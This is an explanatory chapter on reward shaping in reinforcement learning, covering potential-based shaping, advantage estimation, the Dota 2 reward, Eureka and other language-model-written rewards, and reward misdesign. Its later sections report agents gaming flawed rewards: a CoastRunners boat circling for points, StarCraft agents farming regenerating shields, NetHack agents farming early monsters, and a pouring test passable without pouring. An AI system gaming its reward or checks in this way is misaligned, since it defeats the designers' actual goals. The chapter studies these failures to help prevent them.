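The added rewards sum to −1 in every attempt. An attempt that fails in cell 4 earns 3 points on the way and loses 4 at the end, so it scores no better than one that fails immediately. If GRPO scores each rollout by its total reward, subtracting the group's mean removes the −1, and a group in which every attempt fails still has no gradient.

The basic policy gradient weights each action by the sum of the rewards that come after it. From state s_t, the remaining shaping rewards always add up to −Φ(s_t), so shaping changes the weight from G_t to G_t − Φ(s_t). This subtracts a baseline that depends only on the state, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged. With the logistic parameters used earlier, the exact gradient is 1/32 for each cell, with or without shaping. In the 20-step corridor, it stays at about 5 in 10 million.

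Shaping does change the noise in the gradient estimate. The ideal baseline is close to the true expected return, which in the short corridor rises from 1/16 in cell 1 to 1/2 in cell 4, so a potential that rises from 1 to 4 is a poor baseline. When every attempt in a batch fails, the shaped estimate is almost pure noise, as it is with Nie and colleagues' fix for GRPO.

### Why shaping can still help

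In practice, potential-based shaping often does speed up policy-gradient methods, and it does so through the critic. PPO doesn't normally wait for the full return but relies partly on the predictions of its critic, V. The simplest version uses the *one-step advantage*,

$$\delta_t = r_t + F(s_t, s_{t+1}) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This compares what the critic predicted before the action with the reward received plus what it predicts afterwards.

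Suppose the critic is untrained and predicts 0 everywhere. In the first three cells, moving forward then has an advantage of +1, and ending the attempt in cell k has an advantage of −k. Every forward move looks good because the critic's predictions don't yet account for the points the agent will have to give back later. The gradient for cell 1 is now 1/2 instead of 1/32. Without shaping, the same learner would get no gradient in the first three cells.

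As the critic trains on shaped returns, it learns about the later loss. An accurate critic predicts the true expected return minus the potential, which is 1/16 − 1 = −0.9375 in cell 1 and 1/8 − 2 = −1.875 in cell 2. Moving forward from cell 1 then has an advantage of

$$1 + (-1.875) - (-0.9375) = 0.0625$$

This equals the increase in the probability of success, from 1/16 to 1/8, and an accurate critic would give the same value without shaping. The potential has cancelled out, and the gradient is again 1/32.

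The help is therefore temporary, and it has to last until the policy reaches the real reward often enough to learn from it. If the critic learns too quickly, the agent may lose the incentive to go forward before it ever reaches the goal.

Most implementations use something between a one-step advantage and a full return. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues published in 2015, introduced the usual formula:

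$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the one-step advantage remains. At λ = 1 the critic's later predictions cancel out, leaving the full return minus V(s_t). If the critic predicts 0 everywhere, the shaping rewards contribute

$$-\Phi(s_t) + \gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\Phi(s_{t+l+1})$$

to the advantage. The first term is the harmless baseline again. The second favours actions that lead to states with a high potential, and it vanishes at λ = 1. The table gives the expected gradient in the short corridor with shaping and an untrained critic.

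| Cell | λ = 1 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.081 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.059 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.042 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

At the common setting of λ = 0.95, the gain looks modest because the corridor is short. In the 20-step corridor, the same setting gives the first cell a gradient of about 0.07, which is more than 100,000 times the exact gradient, so the untrained critic greatly increases the gradient at the start.

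Schulman and his co-authors pointed out in the same paper that the critic's part of the one-step advantage, γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), has the same form as a shaping reward with V as its potential. A hand-written potential Φ adds to V, so the learner behaves as though its critic had started at Φ instead of 0. Training then corrects that first guess.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, had proved this for Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated return for every action in every state. He compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but has Φ(s) added to all its initial estimates for state s. Given the same experience, both make the same corrections at every step, so their estimates for each action in state s always differ by Φ(s). Because this difference is the same for all actions in a state, the two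 learners behave identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates, as nearly all learners do. The result extends to Sarsa, the algorithm used in the bicycle experiment.

Wiewiora concluded that for a small table, the designer should set the initial values directly instead of using shaping. With a neural network, that is harder to do, so adding rewards may be easier. The equivalence also means that a potential can preserve the optimal policy but make it much harder to find. If the initial estimates are too low, an agent in a goal-directed task may need exponentially many steps to reach the goal even once. If they are too high and the task is deterministic, it needs only polynomially many, because the actions it tries keep turning out worse than estimated, which leads it to try others.

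### What breaks the guarantee

The proof requires the potential to be zero at the end of the rollout. Grześ shows why with a choice between two exits. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the final potential is not set to zero, the agent gets 1,000γ for the first exit and 100 + 10γ for the second. For any γ above 10/99, it prefers the first exit, even though that exit has no task reward.

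The remedy is to set the potential to zero at the end of every rollout, including one cut off by a time limit. If the program stops a robot after 500 steps, the robot's potential must drop to zero at that step, wherever it is standing. The same state can keep its normal potential in another rollout that passes through it. Skipping the shaping reward on the last step isn't enough, because the agent would keep the potential it had built up by the step before.

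This condition also removes a signal that would be useful in a cold start. If the agent in the four-cell corridor kept its potential when it failed, an attempt that failed in cell 4 would score 3 and one that failed in cell 1 would score 0, so GRPO could rank the failures and learn from them. The theorem does not cover this ordinary partial credit, but it may still be safe for other reasons, as in Fu and colleagues' point matching, where no partial solution can beat a correct final answer.

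The discount factor causes a second difficulty. The shaping reward has to use the same γ as the task. With γ = 0.99, a small step forward can earn a negative shaping reward. From a state with a potential of 50, the next state needs a potential of about 50.5 for the shaping reward to reach zero. Some designers therefore drop γ from the shaping reward and keep it in the return. The agent then receives an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step, or 1% of the new state's potential, just for being in a good state, and later rewards never cancel this extra.

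Bonuses that depend on the action or on the agent's history need even more care. With a potential Φ(s, a) that depends on the action, the learner must correct for the potential when choosing between actions, or it can choose wrongly. Potentials that change over time are safe if the learner subtracts the same number on leaving a state that it added on arrival. But Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, says that preserving such guarantees takes extra conditions in modern systems with replay buffers (stores of old experience), learned critics or reward normalization.

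The most common history-dependent bonus rewards the agent for reaching states unlike those it has seen before, so the reward for a given state shrinks during training. This novelty bonus has been important for *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which random play almost never scores a point. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the bonus can teach the agent to seek danger instead of making progress in the game, a habit known as "dancing with skulls".

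Several earlier methods modify such a bonus to preserve the best policy. One adds the bonus as usual but subtracts it all on the last step, another subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay, and a third shrinks the bonus to zero during training. When Forbes and colleagues tested these methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, none did better than the unmodified novelty bonus.

The first of these methods has a problem with long games, because the discounted deduction at the end must match the discounted bonus. With γ = 0.99, a 1-point bonus earned 1,000 steps before the end requires a deduction of about 23,000 points.

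ADOPS changes the bonus only when it would make a worse action score higher than a better one, so the bonuses don't have to cancel. It uses two critics, one for the task reward and one for the bonus. Suppose the better of two actions is worth 10 points in task reward and the worse one 9, and the bonus adds 3 points to the worse one. ADOPS reduces those 3 points to slightly less than 1, so the better action still scores higher. If the bonus had added only half a point, ADOPS would have left it alone, and the agent would have kept its full reward for exploring.

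Forbes and colleagues proved that the ideal version of ADOPS preserves the optimal policies and allows bonuses that no potential could express. ADOPS outperformed both the plain novelty bonus and the earlier conversions on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The ideal version uses the actions' true values, but a real agent has only its critics' estimates. Those estimates are poor early in training, when the agent most needs the bonus.

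### How much faster?

None of these guarantees covers learning speed. A Brown University lecture (2024) notes that a potential that steers the learner the wrong way can waste a great deal of exploration, though the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same. For CartPole, it suggests a potential equal to minus the pole's angle from upright, so that a learner otherwise penalized only for crashing finds out early that tipping is bad.

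*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) gives a theory of when such knowledge saves time. In its example, the agent starts in the middle of a maze with the goal somewhere on the right. A learner that explores systematically will search both halves, but with a rough estimate of each state's value it can ignore the left half.

Their algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, starts from an existing method that gives rarely visited states an exploration bonus, and uses the estimate in two ways. It shrinks the bonus in states with a low estimated value, and it caps the learner's optimistic value for any state at β times the estimate, where β is a safety factor large enough that the cap never falls below the true optimal value. Suppose the learner would otherwise give an unexplored corner an optimistic value of 100 points. If the cap is 5 and the learner has already found a route worth 20,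 it never needs to visit the corner. Gupta and colleagues proved that the amount of experience needed to learn then depends mainly on the number of states that the estimate can't rule out, which may be far smaller than the total.

UCBVI-Shaped still approaches the optimal policy, because its bonuses shrink as it gathers data and the cap is never too low. But it doesn't use potential-based rewards, and it needs a table of states, so the theorem doesn't carry over to PPO or GRPO. Gupta and colleagues remark that people rarely use pure potential-based shaping. Designers usually write rewards by hand and accept the risk of bias.

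The most direct comparison for policy gradients comes from robotics. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, used PPO to train a simulated humanoid robot to run at a commanded speed. They wrote three extra rewards, for staying upright, keeping the body at a height of about 0.6 metres and holding the legs in a sensible position. They did ten training runs with these rewards as plain bonuses at every step, ten with them in potential-based form, and ten without them.

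All three groups reached similar performance within 1,000 updates. The potential-based runs learned slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher task reward, but Jeon and colleagues call the gain in speed marginal. The main benefit was that the rewards were easier to tune. When the team varied the weight of each extra reward from a tenth to ten times its normal value, the potential-based versions were far less affected. With large plain bonuses, training favored the bonus over running. The final reward also varied less between potential-based runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.9 for the plain bonuses and 2.0 without extra rewards.

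The task reward measured at every step how closely the robot followed the commanded speed, so even an untrained policy received useful feedback, and the experiment did not test a cold start. Jeon and colleagues found training unstable with γ in the shaping reward, so they left γ out of that reward but still discounted returns at 0.99. As a result, the strict guarantee that shaping keeps the best policy no longer applied.

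In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the results of shaping can depend heavily on the agent's initial value estimates. They gave a Q-learning agent the perfect potential, V\*, on a 25-by-25 grid. When all initial estimates were 0, the agent found good routes quickly but took a long time to become reliable. When they were +1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps.

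Under this potential, the best action earns 0 and every other action earns slightly less. If the agent's estimates start at +1, every action earns less than its estimate, so the agent has to try them all repeatedly. If the estimates start at −1, the first action it tries earns more than its estimate, even if it's a bad one, and the agent keeps choosing it.

Müller and Kudenko solve this by adding the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except those where a rollout ends. This changes every shaping reward before the last step by exactly b, which the designer can choose to match the initial estimates. The guarantee still holds because the final potential is still zero. But the agent gains or loses the whole constant on the last step, which can make it rush towards any ending or avoid all of them. They therefore consider the shift less suitable for short episodes and for tasks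 where it matters which ending the agent reaches.

Potentials have also found their way into training language models to reason. Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, cut each solution into segments at points where the model is uncertain about the next token. At each cut, they make the model answer immediately, several times over, and use the fraction of correct answers as the potential Φ. The advantage of segment k is then

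$$A_k = R + 0.3\left(\gamma_k\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\right)$$

where R is the reward for the final answer. The factor γ_k falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. A long segment that leaves the potential at 0.8 therefore loses up to 0.08 inside the bracket, while one that leaves it at 0.1 loses only 0.01. The model pays for rambling once it is close to the answer, but hardly at all while it is still looking for a way in.

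Over five mathematics benchmarks and three models, SHAPE scored between 2.6 and 3.8 percentage points higher than GRPO on average and used 23% to 32% fewer tokens. Ai and colleagues deliberately gave up the guarantee that shaping keeps the best policy, because they wanted shorter solutions and the original reward does not depend on length. They instead proved the weaker property that a correct solution always earns more in total than an incorrect one. Even with γ_k fixed at 1, SHAPE would differ from the theorem's setting, because each segment is credited with its own gain in potential but not penalised for later losses. The same happens with a one-step advantage and an untrained critic, but SHAPE has no critic that could learn about those losses, so the push towards a higher potential never fades.

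MRT, an older method used for comparison, has the advantage R + α(R − Φ(s_k)), where α is a constant. The potential Φ(s_k) depends only on the text before the segment, so it acts as a baseline. The exact gradient therefore points in the same direction as with R alone, and MRT keeps the best policy. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of GRPO's on two of the models and 1.5 points higher on the third, and it used 14% to 24% fewer tokens.

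Both methods get their potential from the model's own correct answers. If the model never answers a problem correctly from any point, the potential is zero throughout and neither method adds anything to the reward. In a cold start, the potential has to come from somewhere else, such as a designer's knowledge of the task or a vision-language model that estimates how close an image is to the goal.

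## Dota 2 and Eureka: dense rewards written by hand and by language models

In April 2019, a program called OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. It learned from a dense reward that its designers had written by hand and that lacked the guarantees of potential-based shaping. More recently, researchers have had language models write such rewards.

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each control a *hero*, a character that grows stronger by collecting gold and experience. A team wins by destroying a particular building in the opposing base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that learned the game using PPO. It played 80% of its games against its current self and the rest against older versions. A game lasts about 45 minutes and the program acts on every fourth frame, so one rollout has about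 20,000 steps. At a typical step, a hero has thousands of possible actions.

One side wins every finished game of Dota 2, however badly both play, so a reward for winning would produce different returns from the beginning and avoid a cold start like the one in the corridor. The difficulty is credit assignment, because each game gives only one result for 20,000 decisions by each of five heroes.

Discounting also shrinks the value of a distant win. In their small-scale experiments, Berner and colleagues normally used γ = 0.9993, a horizon of about 180 seconds. At that setting, 5 points for a win 45 minutes away are worth about 0.0000015 points at the start of the game.

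The team therefore added rewards for events that experienced players consider good or bad. These are some of the main entries:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks, a building inside the enemy base | +6 | Whole team |
| Destroying a tower | +2.25 to +4.5 | Whole team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | +0.006 | One hero |
| Gaining one point of experience | +0.002 | One hero |
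| Going from no health to full health | +2 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |

Killing an enemy carries a negative reward because the kill also brings in a lot of gold and experience, which are also rewarded, and the deduction keeps the total from getting too large. For buildings, two thirds of the reward arrives gradually as the building loses health, so an attack that damages a building without destroying it still earns some reward.

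With a 180-second horizon, one unit of gold at the start of a game counts about 4,000 times as much as the eventual win. Early in training, the program went for large group fights instead of building up resources for later. This brought quick wins when it got ahead but left it no way to recover when it fell behind. Over the ten months of training, the team lengthened the horizon to 840 seconds, which makes a win 45 minutes away worth about 0.2 points.

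Berner and colleagues modelled this reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but state that its guarantees do not apply. Health works much like a potential, since losing it subtracts as much reward as regaining it adds. Gold works differently because a hero gets points for gaining gold and keeps those points after spending or losing it, much as the simulated bicycle kept its points after turning away from the goal.

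### Corrections to the Dota 2 reward

Without further changes, both teams could have earned more by leaving each other alone and collecting gold for as long as possible. The designers prevented this by subtracting the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward. If every hero on both sides gains 1,000 gold, each earns 6 points and has 6 subtracted, for a net reward of zero. Any gain for one team is an equal loss for the other, as in the game itself.

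Another problem was that heroes become far more powerful during a game. A hero that struggles to kill one weak creature in the first minutes can later kill many with a single blow, so most of the reward would come late and training would neglect the opening. The designers therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

$$0.6^{\,T/10}$$

where T is the number of minutes played. A barracks destroyed after 30 minutes then earns about 1.3 points instead of 6, while a win still earns 5.

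They also had to decide how far teammates should share rewards. If a hero receives points whenever any of its four teammates does something useful, its own actions explain little of its reward and the gradient is noisy. If it receives only its own points, it has no incentive to make sacrifices for the team. Berner and colleagues combined the two with a parameter τ, which they called *team spirit*:

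$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

Here ρ_i is the reward hero i earned itself and ρ̄ is the team average. Suppose one hero earns 5 points and the others nothing. At τ = 0.3, that hero gets 3.8 points and each teammate gets 0.3. At τ = 1, all five get 1 point. In small-scale tests, τ = 0 worked best at the very start of training, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. In the main run, OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1.

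At one stage, all five heroes stayed together in one of the map's three lanes, which earned good rewards in the short term but gave up the resources in the other two. To correct this, the designers assigned heroes to lanes at random and subtracted 0.15 points for every second a hero spent outside its lane. The correction may have been unnecessary, since a later test found little benefit from it.

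The dense reward also left at least one cold start. A powerful creature called Roshan waits at a fixed spot on the map, and early in training the heroes always lost to it. By the time they were strong enough to win, they would have learned never to go near it. The team solved this by changing the task instead of the reward. They set Roshan's health randomly between zero and full in each training game, so it was sometimes easy to kill.

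### Training on wins alone

Berner and colleagues also ran a small-scale experiment in which the reward depended only on the result of the game. To their surprise, the program learned to beat a hand-scripted opponent consistently. It reached a rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0, the scripted opponent about 100 and the version that beat the world champions 254. A gap of 8.3 points means the higher-rated player wins about 80% of games.

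The win-only run needed much more experience than the program with the full reward to reach the same level. It played the opening less well, but learned to coordinate fights near the end of the game, where the reward was closer. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward, because the win-only run also used a horizon of one hour instead of 180 seconds. The dense reward clearly saved a lot of training, but the experiment was too small to show whether it was necessary for reaching championship level.

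The shaped reward also failed to reflect at least one improvement. While debugging, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, and the altered program won about 55% of its games against the original. Its shaped reward was about the same as before, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had never produced the change.

### Tuning rewards by trial and error

OpenAI's team wrote its reward once, at the start, and made only minor changes afterwards. Most designers seem to need many more attempts. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their latest reward. They trained a policy, looked at the result, adjusted the reward and trained again.

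To study this process, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to solve a small grid puzzle. More than half of the participants were PhD students. The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Each participant chose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

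All the available algorithms could learn from the plain score, a reward of 1 when fed and 0 when hungry, but 97% of the participants added shaping. They each tried about four different rewards, and 53% ended up with a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts of the grid.

One participant chose these values:

- −1 for being hungry and thirsty
- 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty
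- −0.35 for being fed but thirsty
- 1 for being neither

The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking seems sensible. Drinking earns 0.3 on nearly every step, whereas an agent that walks to the food risks turning thirsty on the way and losing a point per step. 83% of the participants chose rewards by ranking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

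A reward can also suit one algorithm and fail with another. Booth and colleagues trained a simple value-learning algorithm with 5,196 rewards, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8, and ranked the rewards by the resulting scores. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Rankings of 107 rewards for PPO and for DDQN, a value-learning method that uses a neural network, were also almost unrelated. The closest match, at 0.25, was between PPO and A2C, another policy-gradient method. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain score with no shaping.

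The participants' own rewards showed the same pattern. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is fairly strict, since participants only had to get the best result with their own algorithm, but it is relevant to research, where people often tune a reward with one algorithm and then use it to compare several.

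The puzzle also had no cold start, so the study does not show that shaping is useless when success is rare. Booth and colleagues recommend keeping two rewards, one that defines the task and another that designers can adjust to speed up learning.

### Rewards that prefer a crash

The same habits appear in work on self-driving cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. At least 13 used shaping, such as rewards for staying in the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. The lane-change penalty could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. Of the ten teams whose papers were studied in detail, eight described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error.

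Knox and colleagues could check nine of the ten rewards by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher score.

Such a reward is easy to write by accident. Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 100 for a crash. On a one-kilometre trip, crashing halfway earns 500 − 100 = 400 points, while staying parked earns nothing. With a penalty of 10,000, staying parked would score better than crashing halfway, but driving would still score better than staying parked for any car that averaged more than 10 kilometres between crashes. This break-even distance is the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre, so requiring 100,000 kilometres between crashes would take a penalty of 100 million points.

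A car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for such a driver, and still count as acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards. The comparison is unfair to one of the nine, which came from a racing game.

A low penalty is practical because an untrained policy crashes all the time. With a realistic penalty, it may learn to stay parked and never gather the experience it needs to improve. To ensure that the final policy is still trained on the real reward, Knox and colleagues suggest either starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

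### Eureka: a language model in the tuning loop

Trial and error is slow for people, but a language model can write a new reward in seconds. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the whole cycle for simulated robots, using GPT-4 to write the rewards. A person supplies a description of the task in ordinary language and a *fitness function*, a short program that measures success. The loop then works as follows:

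1. GPT-4 receives the task description and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the program can observe, such as the position of each fingertip.
2. It writes 16 candidate reward functions as Python programs. Some of them crash, but in every task at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. PPO trains a separate policy with each working candidate, and the fitness function scores the policies.
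4. A script lists how each part of the best reward changed during training, along with the success rate.
5. GPT-4 receives the best reward and this list, and writes 16 new candidates.

The prompt for the last step contains advice that a human designer might give. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward. If one part of the reward barely changes during training, PPO can't improve it in its present form, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. In one example, where the task is to turn an object in a robot hand, GPT-4 first rewarded closeness of the fingers and the right orientation, and later added a term for spinning too fast.

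Ma and colleagues ran five rounds of 16 candidate rewards and repeated the search five times, so each task used up to 400 candidates and nearly as many training runs. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, so the five searches for a task could use up to 40 GPU-days. This is practical only because the simulator runs thousands of robots in parallel, and a real robot could not learn from scratch 400 times.

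The tests covered 29 tasks and ten kinds of robot. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards did better than those written by the tasks' designers on 83% of the tasks. Elsewhere they say its rewards equalled or beat the human ones on 24 tasks, which is also 83%, so the figure seems to include some ties. The average improvement was 52%, on a scale where 0 is the result of training on the fitness function alone and 1 is the result with the human reward. They capped each task's score at 3 so that a few extreme successes would not dominate the average.

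The PPO settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka selected the best of several hundred candidates using the same fitness function that decided the comparison, while the human rewards got no such search. The results therefore show that GPT-4 with a large search can beat an expert's published reward, but not that GPT-4 understands reward design better than experts do.

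The feedback between rounds improved the results. Two rounds of 16 candidates did better than one round of 32. When GPT-4 received only the final success scores, without the history of each part of the reward, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. On several tasks, Ma and colleagues also started the search from the human reward, and the result beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka every time. They suspect that people are good at identifying which quantities matter but less good at combining them.

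Even a good dense reward did not always overcome a cold start. In the hardest task, a robot hand had to spin a pen through a fixed sequence of positions. A policy trained from scratch with Eureka's reward couldn't complete a single cycle. Ma and colleagues instead trained a policy to turn the pen to random positions first, then continued training it on the required sequence with the same reward. The resulting policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row.

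### Repairing generated rewards

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to design rewards with far fewer attempts. They used small grid puzzles with sparse rewards, such as DoorKey-8×8, in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote one reward function, and PPO trained the agent on it.

These first attempts had two common faults. In *reward flooding*, small bonuses add up whether or not the agent finishes the task. In the other, the model misinterprets the data it receives from the puzzle, so the agent is rewarded for the wrong event. More rarely, the bonuses are too small to have any effect.

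Their method checks for these faults after a short trial of 500 attempts. If the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the program warns the language model about flooding. If the average shaped reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The model then revises its code, up to three times, before a full training run of 3,000 attempts.

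On DoorKey-8×8, PPO succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% with a refined reward. On KeyCorridor, a similar puzzle, a single generated reward gave 31.2% success and refinement raised this to 86.7%, though with large differences between runs. The quality of the generated code mattered far more than chance variation in training. On DoorKey-8×8, the standard deviation of success rates was 47.5 percentage points between generated rewards, but only 0.3 points between training runs with the same reward.

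Generated rewards did not help when PPO could already learn without them. On a smaller version of DoorKey, PPO succeeded 99.8% of the time with no shaping and 85.3% with a single generated reward. On LavaGap, where the agent must avoid lava, the rates were 64.4% and 38.2%, and refining the reward recovered only part of the loss.

It is less clear that the automatic diagnosis caused the improvement. When Wang and colleagues put a general list of likely faults into the prompt, without saying which one had occurred, much of the benefit remained. They then gave the same list to three models on two puzzles, with and without refinement, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Asking for four rewards and choosing among them also gave competitive results for the same amount of training. A warning about common mistakes may therefore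 help nearly as much as a diagnosis.

The diagnosis also fails on some tasks. Simulated running has a dense reward for speed but no moment of success, so the flooding test raised false alarms and made the rewards worse. A version of the test based on the trend in returns removed the false alarms but did not reliably improve the running.

### Rewards that are useful only for a while

Eureka trains a policy from scratch with each candidate reward and keeps the reward with the best result. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *RHYVE* that the best reward can change during training. An untrained robot may need points for moving its hand towards a door handle, but once it can grasp the handle, those points may only distract it from opening the door.

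RHyVE tests this by pausing training and making several copies of the learner, including its policy, critic and optimizer state. Each copy trains briefly on a different reward, and RHyVE then scores all of them with the same measure of success. Repeating this at several points in training shows whether one reward stays best or another overtakes it. If the results are too close or inconsistent, RHyVE does not switch rewards.

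Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot arm that has to open a cabinet. Early comparisons were unreliable or favoured the dense reward, because the weak policy rarely reached situations where the other rewards made a difference. Later comparisons consistently favoured a reward closer to the task. The table gives average success scores over eight runs.

| Training schedule | Best score during training | Final score |
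|---|---|---|
| Task-like reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Short warm-up with the dense reward, then switch | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Warm-up twice as long, then switch | 0.233 | 0.089 |
| Short warm-up, then switch with a potential from the old critic | 0.314 | 0.036 |

The short warm-up did best on both measures, but even its policies lost more than half of their peak performance by the end. Results also varied widely between runs, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that one schedule suits every task. The same warm-up raised the best score from 0.145 to 0.207 with one set of rewards from language models and from 0.211 to 0.639 with another.

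In the last row of the table, Wu and colleagues used a learned potential to soften the switch. They set Φ to the predictions of the old critic, which had learned to predict returns under the dense reward. The theorem on potential-based shaping holds for any potential, but this one may have guided the policy back towards the behaviour that the dense reward favoured.

A vision-language model could supply a potential without any reward code by scoring how well a camera image matches a written description of the goal. If the robot received this score as a reward at every step, it could earn points indefinitely by holding a pose that looked almost right. With the score as a potential, the robot would earn points mainly for raising the score, and scoring errors could slow learning but not change the best policy.

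### Who writes the success test?

These methods remove much of the work of adjusting rewards by hand, but a person still has to write the test that judges the results and check that it measures the right thing. Eureka needs a fitness function to choose between candidates, Wang and colleagues' diagnosis needs a success rate, and RHyVE needs a common score for its copies. For the grid puzzles, people also had to provide clearly labelled information about events such as picking up a key.

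A success test is usually much shorter than a dense reward. Eureka's test for opening a cabinet is a single line that checks whether the door has moved past a certain point. But short tests can also be wrong. In one of the 29 tasks, two robot hands must pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but the test checks only whether the spout is close to the bucket. A policy could pass without pouring anything, and a better search for rewards would not reveal the mistake.

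Ma and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem when they trained a simulated humanoid to run. The fitness function measured only forward speed. In a second experiment, GPT-4 revised the reward after a person watched the results and described in plain language what should change. The new policy ran a little more slowly but with a steadier gait, and a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it to the one that had scored best on the fitness function.

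## A boat race and scored reasoning steps: when the added reward replaces the task

In the video game CoastRunners, players try to win a boat race, but they score points for hitting targets along the route and get none for progress itself. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained with this score as its reward, on the assumption that a high score would mean a good race. The program learned to circle in an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after each hit, timing its laps to hit them just as they came back. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and went the wrong way round the track, but its average score was 20% higher than human players'.

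DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. The same fault made the simulated bicycle ride in circles. In the boat race, though, the game's designers wrote the bonus for people who already know that the goal is to win.

### When circling beats finishing

Suppose that finishing ends the attempt and earns 20 points, while a loop elsewhere on the track earns 1 point every 10 steps for as long as the boat stays there. With discount factor γ, the loop is worth

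$$\gamma^{10} + \gamma^{20} + \gamma^{30} + \cdots = \frac{\gamma^{10}}{1 - \gamma^{10}}$$

At γ = 0.99, circling is worth about 9.5 points. A finish n steps away is worth 20γⁿ, which is 12.1 points from 50 steps away and 7.3 points from 100. The best policy is therefore to finish when the boat is within about 74 steps of the line and to circle when it is further back, as it is at the start of a race.

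At γ = 0.999 the loop is worth about 99 points, so circling returns more than finishing from every point on the course. Even if the prize for finishing were 100 points, finishing would return more only from the last five steps. A longer horizon helped OpenAI's Dota 2 program by giving more weight to a distant win, but here it favors the wrong policy.

Whether such a loop exists depends on the environment as well as the reward. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes from AI researchers, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) think the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the track had no lagoon. They also describe agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that regenerate. Killing such a unit ends the reward from it, so the agents repeatedly let the shields recover and shot them down again.

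The goal of NetHack, a dungeon game, is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that rewarding only success gives no usable signal. Because of this cold start, researchers commonly train on the game score instead, which is risky. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels, killing monsters.

### More capable policies can do worse

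Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens to such failures as policies become more capable. They used four simulations: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. In each, they trained policies on a flawed *proxy reward* and measured the *true reward* separately. Their nine proxies had three kinds of fault:

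- **Wrong weights.** The proxy includes the right quantities in the wrong proportions, such as commute time with too small a penalty for acceleration.
- **Wrong quantity.** The proxy measures something else that seems to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of average commute time.
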